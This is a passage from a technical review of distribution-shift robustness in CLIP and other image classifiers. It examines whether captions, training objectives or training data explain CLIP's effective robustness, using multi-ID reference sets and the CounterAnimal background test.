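This mechanism needs detailed captions and many classes. Let α be the strength of the shortcut relative to the true feature, β the strength with which features appear in other classes' pictures, and m half the number of classes. Captions must then mention at least this fraction of the features unrelated to the picture's own class:

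((1 + β)α² − 1 + β) / ((1 − β)β²(m − 1))

Above this threshold the contrastive model is always right, and below it the model is right at most half the time. Xue and colleagues give an example with α = 10 and β = 1/3, where an ordinary classifier has at most 60% accuracy. With those values and 10,000 classes, captions would have to mention 36% of the other features to reach the threshold. With fewer than about 3,580 classes, even complete captions would not be enough. Weaker shortcuts need fewer classes, but the mechanism still depends on having enough classes and sufficiently detailed captions.

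### Whether richer captions are the missing ingredient

Xue and colleagues first used handwritten digits to test how caption detail affects robustness. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and background colour matched the answer in 99.5% of training pictures but was random in the test. Contrastive training beat label training when the simulated captions gave the exact digit, but it lost much of its robustness when the captions gave only the group. Naming the exact shade of the background made little difference, as the theory predicts.

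Their main comparison on real photographs is less informative. On two captioned collections, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, they found that models trained with CLIP's loss had higher OOD accuracy than label-trained models at the same ID accuracy. But they trained only small networks on top of frozen encoders from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. The experiment therefore tested which loss better preserves CLIP's robustness, not which loss creates it. The contrastive models also had lower ID accuracy and about the same OOD accuracy as the label-trained models, so their relative robustness was close to zero.

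In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch and found that robustness fell when they stopped the loss from contrasting images and captions of the same class. The images and captions themselves stayed the same, so this is good evidence that same-class contrasting contributes to robustness within contrastive training, but it does not show that contrastive training produces more robust models than training on labels.

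The theory is compatible with the null result on ImageNet-Captions, since Flickr captions usually name the object but say little about its appearance. The YFCC-15M test is harder to reconcile with it. Xue and colleagues argue that training a classifier on labels brings the shortcut back, even if the image encoder learned by contrasting pictures. But Fang and colleagues trained a SimCLR classifier this way, and it was about as robust as CLIP trained on the same photographs. OpenAI's captions also came from the web, so they may have been no more detailed than Flickr's.

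*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* tests caption detail more directly. It introduces JANuS, a collection of four training sets covering 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers trained ResNet-50 image encoders with several kinds of text on one of these sets, OpenImages-100, which has about 135,000 pictures. OOD accuracy here is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

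| Training on OpenImages-100 | ImageNet accuracy, 100 classes (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, Flickr text | 26.0 | 11.8 |
| Contrastive, captions written by a model | 29.8 | 14.8 |
| Contrastive, captions written by a model or a person | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| Contrastive, captions made from the labels | 69.4 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary label training | 66.7 | 36.7 |

Descriptive captions improved both ImageNet and OOD accuracy, but the models show no consistent sign of moving off the trend. Between the first and third rows, ImageNet accuracy rises by 0.40 on the logit scale and OOD accuracy by 0.29. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the models are inaccurate and people wrote captions for only about 16,000 of the pictures.

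The last two rows isolate the effect of the loss, since both models learned from the same pictures and labels. On the logit scale, the contrastive model is ahead by 0.12 on ImageNet and 0.14 on the shifted sets, about what a trend with a slope of 1 would predict. When both models were trained on an eighth of the ImageNet-based set, the contrastive model's accuracy was 4.1 points lower on ImageNet but 0.4 points higher OOD, which suggests an effective robustness of two or three points. These are single runs, and the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its OOD accuracy, so a small benefit from the loss remains possible.

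### Label training on 2.4 million images

The study's main claim is that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labeled images is about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

| Training set | Images | ImageNet accuracy, 100 classes (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet-100 and OpenImages-100 | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.2 |
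| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| All of ImageNet | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| JANuS with more Flickr images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 85.2 | 71.8 |

The two rows with about a million images each clearly support the data explanation. The network trained on JANuS has lower ImageNet accuracy than the one trained on ImageNet but 15 points higher OOD accuracy, and neither learned from captions. Images from several sources can evidently move a label-trained network well above the ImageNet trend.

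The comparison with CLIP is less favourable to the label-trained network than the claim suggests. The network's OOD accuracy is within two points of CLIP's, but its ID accuracy is 7.5 points higher. Its accuracy drops 22.5 points from ID to OOD, while CLIP's drops 13.4. CLIP therefore still appears to have more effective robustness, though the study deliberately avoided that measure because its models had such different training sets. CLIP's figures are also averages over ten groups of 100 ImageNet classes, while the other networks were tested on one group.

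The labels for the 2.4 million images also came from a CLIP model, so the network may have inherited some of what CLIP learned from its own data. With about 1.1 million images, labels from a Swin transformer gave 65.5% average OOD accuracy, and labels made by matching words in captions gave 59.4%. High OOD accuracy is therefore possible without CLIP's labels. But the images differ from OpenAI's, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of CLIP's objective.

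### Generative classifiers

Training generative classifiers is a larger change of objective, and it has produced some effective robustness without changing the training images. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given an image, whereas a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each class and picks the class that makes the image most probable. It therefore has to model the whole image, not just the cues that separate the classes.

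Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, built such a classifier from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Their Diffusion Classifier adds random noise ε to a test picture to give a noisy picture xₜ. For each class c, the model predicts the noise as ε̂(xₜ, c). After repeating this 250 times per class, the classifier chooses

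the class c with the smallest average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²

If the picture shows a Samoyed, telling the model "Samoyed" should help it separate the noise from the dog. All the models in the table were trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 4.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 32.1 | 11.9 |
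| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 67.5 | 36.8 | 16.7 |
| Diffusion Classifier, 512 pixels | 79.1 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 30.2 |

The Diffusion Classifier has 15 to 25 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-A at its two resolutions, but no improvement on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the higher-resolution version is about 1 point below the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues. On ObjectNet, it scores 5 points lower than ResNet-101 despite having higher ImageNet accuracy.

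ImageNet-A's filter probably explains part of this difference. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that a generative classifier may make different mistakes from the ResNet-50 used to filter the images. The vision transformers (ViTs) also score much higher than ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A, which supports this explanation. The Diffusion Classifier leads ViT-L/16 by 13.5 points on ImageNet-A, although ViT-L/16 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Part of that lead may come from how little the classifier resembles a ResNet-50.

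Later experiments used test sets without that filter. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative and ordinary classifiers from scratch on the same data. Two of their five datasets are new to this report. The CelebA task is to predict whether a person's hair is blond, and the dataset has few blond men. The CivilComments task is to predict whether a written comment is toxic. Shifted accuracy is accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst-scoring group for the others.

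| Dataset | Ordinary: ID / shifted (%) | Generative: ID / shifted (%) | Generative classifier's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 | On the trend |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 | On the trend |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 | Above it |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 | Above it |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 | Possibly above it |

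The ordinary trend already predicts the large gain on Waterbirds from the higher ID accuracy, so the gain is not effective robustness. On CelebA, the generative classifier's gain over standard training is real, but the simpler change of balancing the classes gave an ordinary classifier nearly the same worst-group accuracy (68.9%) and higher ID accuracy (94.1%).

CivilComments provides the cleanest test of the objective, because the researchers also trained the same network architecture both ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network predicted the label from the comment and 61.4% when it modelled the comment given the label. Training the label-predicting network to predict the comment's words as well did not help (35.4%), so the gain came from modelling the comment given its label rather than from learning more about language in general. However, modelling the comment this way also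 lowered ID accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak call generative classifiers the first algorithmic approach with effective robustness. That claim is too broad, given the gains from adversarial training on ImageNet-R. They also explain why the method does not always win, using a two-class setting with a core feature, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and many noisy features. Their simple generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, gives each independent feature the weight

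weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

The core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. With unlimited training data, the formula gives the core feature 20 times the shortcut's influence when the core feature's standard deviation is 0.15, but only 1.25 times when it is 0.6. In the simulations, the generative classifier largely ignored the shortcut at 0.15, but at 0.6 it did worse than ordinary training, both ID and OOD.

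Xue and colleagues propose nearly the reverse mechanism. Variation in the core feature raises its weight in their contrastive model and lowers it in the generative one. Together, the two theories therefore do not show that richer objectives help in general. Whether each objective helps depends on the data, and neither theory measures which condition holds for ImageNet photographs.

### Caption-trained and image-only encoders

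*Data or Language Supervision* (2025), the most controlled recent comparison for CLIP, found no benefit from captions on ImageNetV2. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same vision transformer and number of passes over the data. DINO uses no text and learns by relating altered views of the same image. The team then trained a new last layer on each encoder with labelled images.

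| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| DINO | 66.4 | 53.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 |

Both encoders are within 0.2 points of the ImageNetV2 line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, DINO's lead over the caption-trained encoder grows slightly. Captions did help that encoder distinguish similar categories. It identified car models with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for DINO. Language supervision can therefore help a model tell similar categories apart without making it more robust to these shifts.

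The test could still miss an advantage that CLIP has only as a zero-shot classifier, because training a last layer on ImageNet's labels also reduced the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. An image-only encoder cannot classify zero-shot, because it has no way to compare a picture with a class name. The study also did not test renditions, where captions might matter most. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors depend more on what an image shows, while DINO's depend more on colour and style.

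Ten million images is also a small training set by current standards. Liu and colleagues point to *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), by Fan, Tong and colleagues, which extended the comparison of DINO and CLIP to models with 7 billion parameters. High scores on the ImageNet shifts from Meta's image-only DINOv3 would be weaker evidence about language, because its training data includes pictures similar to those in the benchmarks. DINOv3 and OpenAI's CLIP also differ in both training images and objective, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the objective.

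## What happens when the in-distribution reference set changes

Most measurements of CLIP's effective robustness use ImageNet accuracy as the in-distribution (ID) accuracy. This suits a network trained on ImageNet, but for a CLIP model trained on YFCC or LAION, ImageNet is itself a somewhat shifted test set. The model's ImageNet accuracy may be low for what it has learned, and the trend then predicts a low out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The model would look robust partly because that prediction was too low. Shi and colleagues tested this by changing the reference set.

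### The ranking reverses

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on all or part of YFCC-15M. The ImageNet group included ordinary classifiers and CLIP models that learned from template captions. They plotted every model's ImageNetV2 accuracy twice, once against its ImageNet accuracy and once against its accuracy on a test set taken from YFCC-15M.

Each group formed a clear line in both plots. When plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC line was higher except at very low accuracies, which agrees with what Fang and colleagues had reported. When plotted against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet line was mostly higher. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen.

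| Invented model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | YFCC accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Trained on YFCC | 50 | 70 | 50 |

The ImageNet and YFCC models have the same OOD accuracy, but which one looks more robust depends on the reference set. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC model looks more robust because its ID accuracy is 20 points lower. The ranking reverses with YFCC as the reference, because the ImageNet model then has the lower ID accuracy.

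Part of the reversal was predictable because Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet, so it resembles the ImageNet models' training data much more than it resembles YFCC. The result was milder on ImageNet-R, which has no such tie to ImageNet's photographs. The YFCC models led there at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the two groups scored about the same at equal YFCC accuracy.

The pattern also appears without captions or CLIP's loss. Shi and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on mixtures of the two, then tested them on CIFAR-10.2. The ImageNet-trained networks did better than CIFAR-10-trained networks with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but worse than those with the same ImageNet accuracy. A mismatch between the training data and the reference set is evidently enough to make a model look robust.

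### Predicting from two reference sets

The remedy Shi and colleagues propose is multi-ID effective robustness, which uses one ID test set for each training distribution in the comparison. With two of them, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets. The weights w_x and w_y and the offset b come from a linear regression on the baseline models. Effective robustness is still the measured OOD accuracy minus the prediction. On the logit scale, the single-ID baseline is a line and this one is a plane.

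With w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.42, the plane predicts an OOD accuracy of 50% for both invented models, so both have zero effective robustness. For a model with 70% accuracy on both ImageNet and YFCC, the plane predicts 60.5%, and the model would have positive effective robustness only if its OOD accuracy were higher than that.

Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained models on random subsets of each dataset, from 5% to 50% of its size, and on mixtures, such as 10% of one dataset with 90% of the other. For LAION they used LAION-15M, a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M. They included both single-dataset and mixture models in the regression so that the baseline would not favour either dataset.

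YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so the team labelled test pictures by word matching, much as Fang and colleagues had labelled training pictures. They searched Flickr tags in YFCC and whole captions in LAION. For each class with at least 100 matched pictures, they put 50 in the test set and left those out of training.

This produced 22,550 YFCC pictures in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION pictures in 408 classes. The labels are only as accurate as the text they come from. Someone may tag a photograph "church" when it shows the street outside, and a model trained on YFCC could learn to label such pictures the same way. That would raise its YFCC accuracy without making it better at recognising churches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labelling could produce better test sets.

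They also restricted every comparison to the classes that all the test sets share. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) used shifted ImageNet sets as the reference without this restriction, and all its average effective robustness values were negative. The paper attributes this to reference sets that lack some of the classes in the other test sets. For example, ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000.

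### How much of the lead disappears

When the team added the second reference set, the LAION models' average effective robustness across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and the YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

The single-ID values are not comparable with those in earlier studies, which fitted the line to ImageNet models alone. Here the line was fitted to all the models, including those trained on LAION, so it lay between the two groups. The LAION models averaged 5.96 points above the line and the ImageNet models 5.05 points below it. The LAION models therefore led by about 11 points, nearly twice their average above the line. The table gives this difference between the groups' averages for each shifted set.

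| Shifted test set | LAION lead, ImageNet reference (points) | LAION lead, both references (points) | R², ImageNet reference | R², both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 18.9 | −0.1 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 16.3 | −0.4 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

On ImageNet-R, one line fits these models very poorly (R² = 0.216) because models with different training data follow different trends. The plane's predictions are off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 9.2 for the line.

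That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because two parallel lines in three-dimensional space always lie on a common plane. If the ImageNet models and the LAION models follow roughly parallel trends, a plane can pass through both groups whatever caused the gap between them, including a real difference in robustness.

As a stricter test, Shi and colleagues refitted the plane without the models trained on mixtures, then used it to predict those models' OOD accuracy. For mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, the average error rose from 1.2 to 1.6 points on ImageNet-R, from 2.0 to 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 1.5 to 2.9 on ObjectNet. So the plane does more than separate two groups. The LAION accuracy of a model trained on a mixture is a fairly good guide to how far its OOD accuracy has moved toward that of the LAION models, though less so on ObjectNet.

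Multi-ID effective robustness is less useful for ranking models that share a training set. Shi and colleagues ranked the LAION models on ImageNetV2 by this measure and by single-ID effective robustness with LAION as the reference. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.49. The models differ by only about half a point after the adjustment, so their order may be mostly noise. Shi and colleagues do not intend the multi-ID measure to replace the single-ID one in such cases.

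### Models that did not help to fit the plane

The team then applied the planes to models that had not been used to fit them. Some came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Others came from *SLIP* (2021), which trains one image encoder on two tasks at once, matching pictures with captions as CLIP does and matching altered copies of a picture as SimCLR does. The team also fine-tuned its own CLIP models on ImageNet, in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

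| Model | Training data | Average, ImageNet reference (points) | Average, both references (points) | Highest remaining value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 22.59 | 1.30 | 7.49 (ImageNet-R) |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 3.12 (ImageNet-R) |
| CLIP, from the SLIP project | YFCC-15M | 5.35 | −1.34 | 1.49 (ObjectNet) |
| SLIP | YFCC-15M | 10.56 | 3.19 | 5.75 (ImageNet-R) |
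| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION-15M, then ImageNet | −1.29 | 2.01 | 7.50 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| WiSE-FT | LAION-15M, then ImageNet | 8.29 | 4.68 | 10.21 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC-15M, then ImageNet | 3.30 | 1.63 | 4.41 (ImageNet-Sketch) |

The LAION-400M result is the most striking, but the 1.30 average combines a large gain with two small losses. The model stays 7.49 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and falls about 1.3 points below it on both ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. It is also a vision transformer trained on 400 million pairs, while the plane comes mostly from ResNets and from CLIP models trained on at most 15 million pairs. The prediction probably extends beyond the range of accuracies used to fit the plane.

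Some of the downloaded models had probably also been trained on the test pictures and their captions. Shi and colleagues kept the LAION test pictures out of their own training runs, but those pictures came from a sample of LAION-400M, which OpenCLIP had already used to train some of the downloaded models. This overlap would raise a model's LAION accuracy, and with it the OOD accuracy that the plane predicts, so the remaining 7.49 points could be an underestimate. The same applies to the downloaded models trained on YFCC-15M. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this, and the size of the effect is unknown.

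SLIP allows a more direct comparison because it was trained on the same YFCC photographs as the CLIP models from the same project. It averages 4.5 points more effective robustness than those models with both references. Its lead on ObjectNet is 3.5 points, which renditions cannot explain. This is some evidence that the training objective contributes, although most other comparisons of models trained on the same images did not show such an effect.

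Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion from it, because SimCLR's altered copies may change the training distribution. Cropping and recolouring produce new pictures but add no new objects or scenes. Whether to count these pictures as data or as part of the method is partly a matter of definition. The SLIP models also vary widely on ImageNet-R, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of two models, so it is unclear what the resulting model's training distribution is or which ID test sets would match it. Shi and colleagues reach no verdict on WiSE-FT either.

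Adding a second reference set does not always lower effective robustness. For models pre-trained on LAION and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, adding it raised the average from −1.29 to 2.01 points. This is probably because training on ImageNet lowered their accuracy on LAION images, so the plane predicted a lower OOD accuracy. A model could therefore appear more robust because it had lost some of what it learned from LAION.

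### Whether the second reference removes the effect itself

Multi-ID effective robustness may be subject to what statisticians call over-controlling, which means adjusting for something through which the cause has its effect. For example, researchers who compared heart attack rates only between patients with the same blood pressure would miss much of the benefit of a drug that works by lowering blood pressure. Similarly, if LAION makes models robust by showing them drawings, and the LAION test set contains drawings, then accuracy on that set partly measures the robustness gained from LAION.

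This objection is an inference from how the test set was built, not a published finding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renditions make up 8–14% of a deduplicated LAION. At that rate, the LAION test set would contain 1,600 to 2,800 renditions. The true number could differ because Shi and colleagues selected images by caption and balanced the classes, and they did not sort the set by style.

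Even a small share of renditions in the LAION test set could matter. Suppose two models each have 60% accuracy on ImageNet and on LAION's photographs, and 10% of the pictures in the LAION test set are renditions.

| Invented model | Accuracy on renditions (%) | LAION test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without drawings | 20 | 56 |
| Trained with drawings | 60 | 60 |

The two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, but the second is 40 points more accurate on renditions. A plane can still give both models zero effective robustness if its weight on LAION accuracy is very large, about 11 here, so that a 4-point difference on the LAION test predicts a 40-point difference on renditions. The regression would produce a plane this steep only if many models showed the same pattern. Models trained on subsets of two sources could show it.

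Shi and colleagues note that test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may be less out-of-distribution (OOD) for models trained on large web collections, and may overlap with the training data. They treat this as a limit on what the OOD sets measure, but it also affects the in-distribution measurement, because the same renditions can appear in the LAION reference set.

The objection is weaker for new photographs. On ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs like ImageNet's, the LAION models' lead fell from 2.6 points to about zero. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that removing renditions from the training data left CLIP's lead on photographic shifts intact, so renditions probably don't explain the lead that the second reference removed on ImageNetV2.

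Taking the drawings out of the LAION test set would not fully answer the objection, because a model's LAION accuracy also reflects how much LAION data it trained on. If cluttered web photographs help a model with ObjectNet, the models that learned from them will tend to have higher LAION accuracy, and the plane will predict their ObjectNet gain from that accuracy. A value near zero therefore shows only that accuracy on pictures like the training data predicts the advantage, not that the training data gave no advantage.

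For renditions, better evidence comes from changing the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on LAION photographs alone, and its accuracy on renditions was much closer to the ImageNet trend. They did not adjust for LAION accuracy, so over-controlling cannot explain their result. The result does not rely on the plane, and it supports Shi and colleagues' main point that CLIP has no large general advantage on styles missing from its training data.

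A cleaner test would combine the two methods by training models on ImageNet, on LAION's photographs and on mixtures of both, and using a LAION test set with only photographs. ImageNet-R would then be unfamiliar to every model, and a positive residual would be hard to attribute to drawings in either the training data or the reference set.

### Better on shifted images, or better at generalising

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from using one number to answer two questions. Someone choosing a classifier may want to know whether CLIP does better on shifted images than an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy. It does, often by a wide margin, and adding a reference set does not change any of those accuracies.

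*Interpreting CLIP*, a later analysis of what robust models have learned, accepts that no model stands out when YFCC is the source distribution, but keeps ImageNet as the reference because most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts away from it. This is reasonable for a study of ImageNet shifts, but it doesn't address the argument that using ImageNet as the reference favours models trained on other data.

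The same paper found that in many CLIP models with high effective robustness on the single-ID measure, a few numbers in the image vector are far larger than the rest. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions and classifiers trained on ImageNet lack these outlier features. The robust models were also trained on web-scale collections or other varied image-text data, so the outlier features could reflect that training rather than an ability to generalise.

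A researcher may instead want to know whether CLIP generalises better from whatever it trained on. Comparing models at equal ImageNet accuracy is then wrong, because it ignores how well each model does on data like its own training data. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers in this sense. Their evidence is fairly strong for models trained on up to 15 million pairs, where the average residuals are within a point of zero. It is weaker for larger models, and over-controlling could hide a real advantage by absorbing it into the plane.

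This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness depends more on its training data than it first appears. Both teams attribute CLIP's lead on ImageNet shifts to the data. They disagree about whether an advantage that comes from the data should count as effective robustness, though a dataset that raises accuracy on sketches is useful to a developer either way.

### What the method needs

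Multi-ID effective robustness assumes that the ID test sets are closer to one another than to the shifted set. This is probably true of photographs from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION when the shifted set consists of black-and-white sketches. It is doubtful for ImageNetV2, which is closer to ImageNet than YFCC or LAION is. Shi and colleagues did not study how the distance between the reference sets affects the result, or how to compare models whose training data have very little in common.

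The comparison also requires a usable trend within each group of models, and the researchers left out ImageNet-A because of its filter. They compared only two training distributions at a time because adding a third would require a third test set and many more trained models.

The most serious limit is access to the training data, because nobody can build a matching ID test set for a model whose developer keeps its data private, as OpenAI has done with CLIP's. The leads that first drew attention to CLIP therefore have no multi-ID counterpart. A LAION test set could substitute only if LAION closely resembles OpenAI's collection, and only OpenAI can check that. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) complains more broadly that outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of how far the training data overlap with the test sets.

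## What happens when the shifted test set changes

The choice of shifted test set can favour one family of models, just as the choice of reference set can. Researchers built several of the sets on which CLIP does best, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, to expose weaknesses in ImageNet models. A model trained on web images may rely on other cues that these sets don't remove.

### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

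In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP. To build their test set, CounterAnimal, they downloaded recent photographs of many ImageNet animals, 300 to 800 per animal, from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear or mislabelled pictures by hand and sorted the rest by background, such as snow, grass or sky.

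They then used a CLIP model to choose the final pictures. The model had a ViT-B/32 image encoder, was trained on LAION-400M, and classified each picture using all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options. They kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The 7,174 photographs with the best background for each animal became the easy group, and the 5,926 with the worst became the hard group. For example, polar bears are on snow in the easy group and on grass in the hard group, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 70.9%.

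| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

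Every CLIP model loses accuracy on the hard group, including those trained on other data, so the backgrounds also mislead models other than the one used to select them. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP loses 16.5 points and the ImageNet network loses 10.0. But the CLIP model also starts 12 points lower on the easy group. VGG-11, an older ImageNet network that nearly matches CLIP's accuracy on that group, drops slightly more.

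### Selection by one family's mistakes

Choosing test images that CLIP misclassifies biases the comparison against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A's filter biases it against networks like ResNet-50. If two models were equally accurate overall and equally sensitive to backgrounds, but had trouble with different backgrounds, a test set built from one model's mistakes would make that model look less robust.

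| Invented model | Snow (%) | Grass (%) | Rock (%) | Water (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Each model looks fragile on the test set built from its own mistakes. If a tester uses model A to select the backgrounds, snow is the easy one and grass is the hard one. From easy to hard, A's accuracy drops 20 points and model B's does not drop. If the tester uses B instead, water is easy and rock is hard, so B drops 20 points and A gains 10.

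Wang and colleagues say their method is biased towards CLIP because they wanted to find CLIP's shortcuts. As a control, they repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and called the result CounterAnimal-I. They also retested the CLIP models on the original set with OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of the single template used for selection.

The estimates of effective robustness below use the accuracies they report and a line fitted on the logit scale to their ImageNet networks. The line predicts accuracy on the hard group from accuracy on the easy group. Both the line and the CLIP average exclude the selecting model.

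| Test set | Selecting model | Selecting model's ρ (points) | Average ρ of CLIP models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, one prompt | CLIP ViT-B/32 | −9.9 | −2.2 |
| CounterAnimal, 80 prompts | CLIP ViT-B/32 | −3.0 | +0.1 |
| CounterAnimal-I, one prompt | ImageNet ResNet-50 | −5.8 | +7.1 |

In both one-prompt rows, the selecting model is well below the line on its own test set. Changing the selecting model moves CLIP's average by about 9 points, from a small deficit to a clear lead. Changing the prompts alone removes the deficit. Wang and colleagues noticed that their selection had overfitted mainly to the prompt, but kept their conclusion because ImageNet models still generally had higher accuracy and smaller drops. After accounting for accuracy on the easy group, CounterAnimal is weak evidence that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet models. It is better evidence that CLIP has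 background shortcuts of its own, and that its large lead on the usual test sets does not extend to those shortcuts.

The midpoint between −2.2 and +7.1 isn't a neutral estimate of CLIP's advantage either. The ImageNet networks were all trained on the same images, so a background that misleads ResNet-50 probably misleads most of them. The CLIP models were trained on several different datasets, so they may share fewer shortcuts.

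Accounting for accuracy also complicates the paper's advice on improving CLIP. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and carefully filtered training data reduced the drop, while more data alone did not, and they report the same pattern for effective robustness. But the benefit of size is hard to see when effective robustness is measured from the ImageNet line. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the hard group rises from 53% for ViT-B/16 to 77% for the largest model, while ρ stays between −1.5 and −3.8 with no steady improvement. The larger models recognise these animals much better, mostly because they are more accurate in general.

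### Whether the background causes the drop

If CLIP learned these shortcuts from its training data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. To check this, Wang and colleagues used a search tool for LAION-5B to find the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, then counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times, so frequency does not explain every case. The counts are also small, and the top search results are not a random sample.

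Other differences between the two groups contribute to the drop. The selecting model's accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees, but a flying vulture also has a different pose from a perched one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, object size and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that masks out the background. The gap between the groups stayed at about 10% for one of the stronger models and about 6% for another, with or without the mask, so the background can't be the only cause.

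However, CLIP does use backgrounds, as shown by results on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. No model was used to choose its pictures. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. These figures don't include any network trained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than such networks do.

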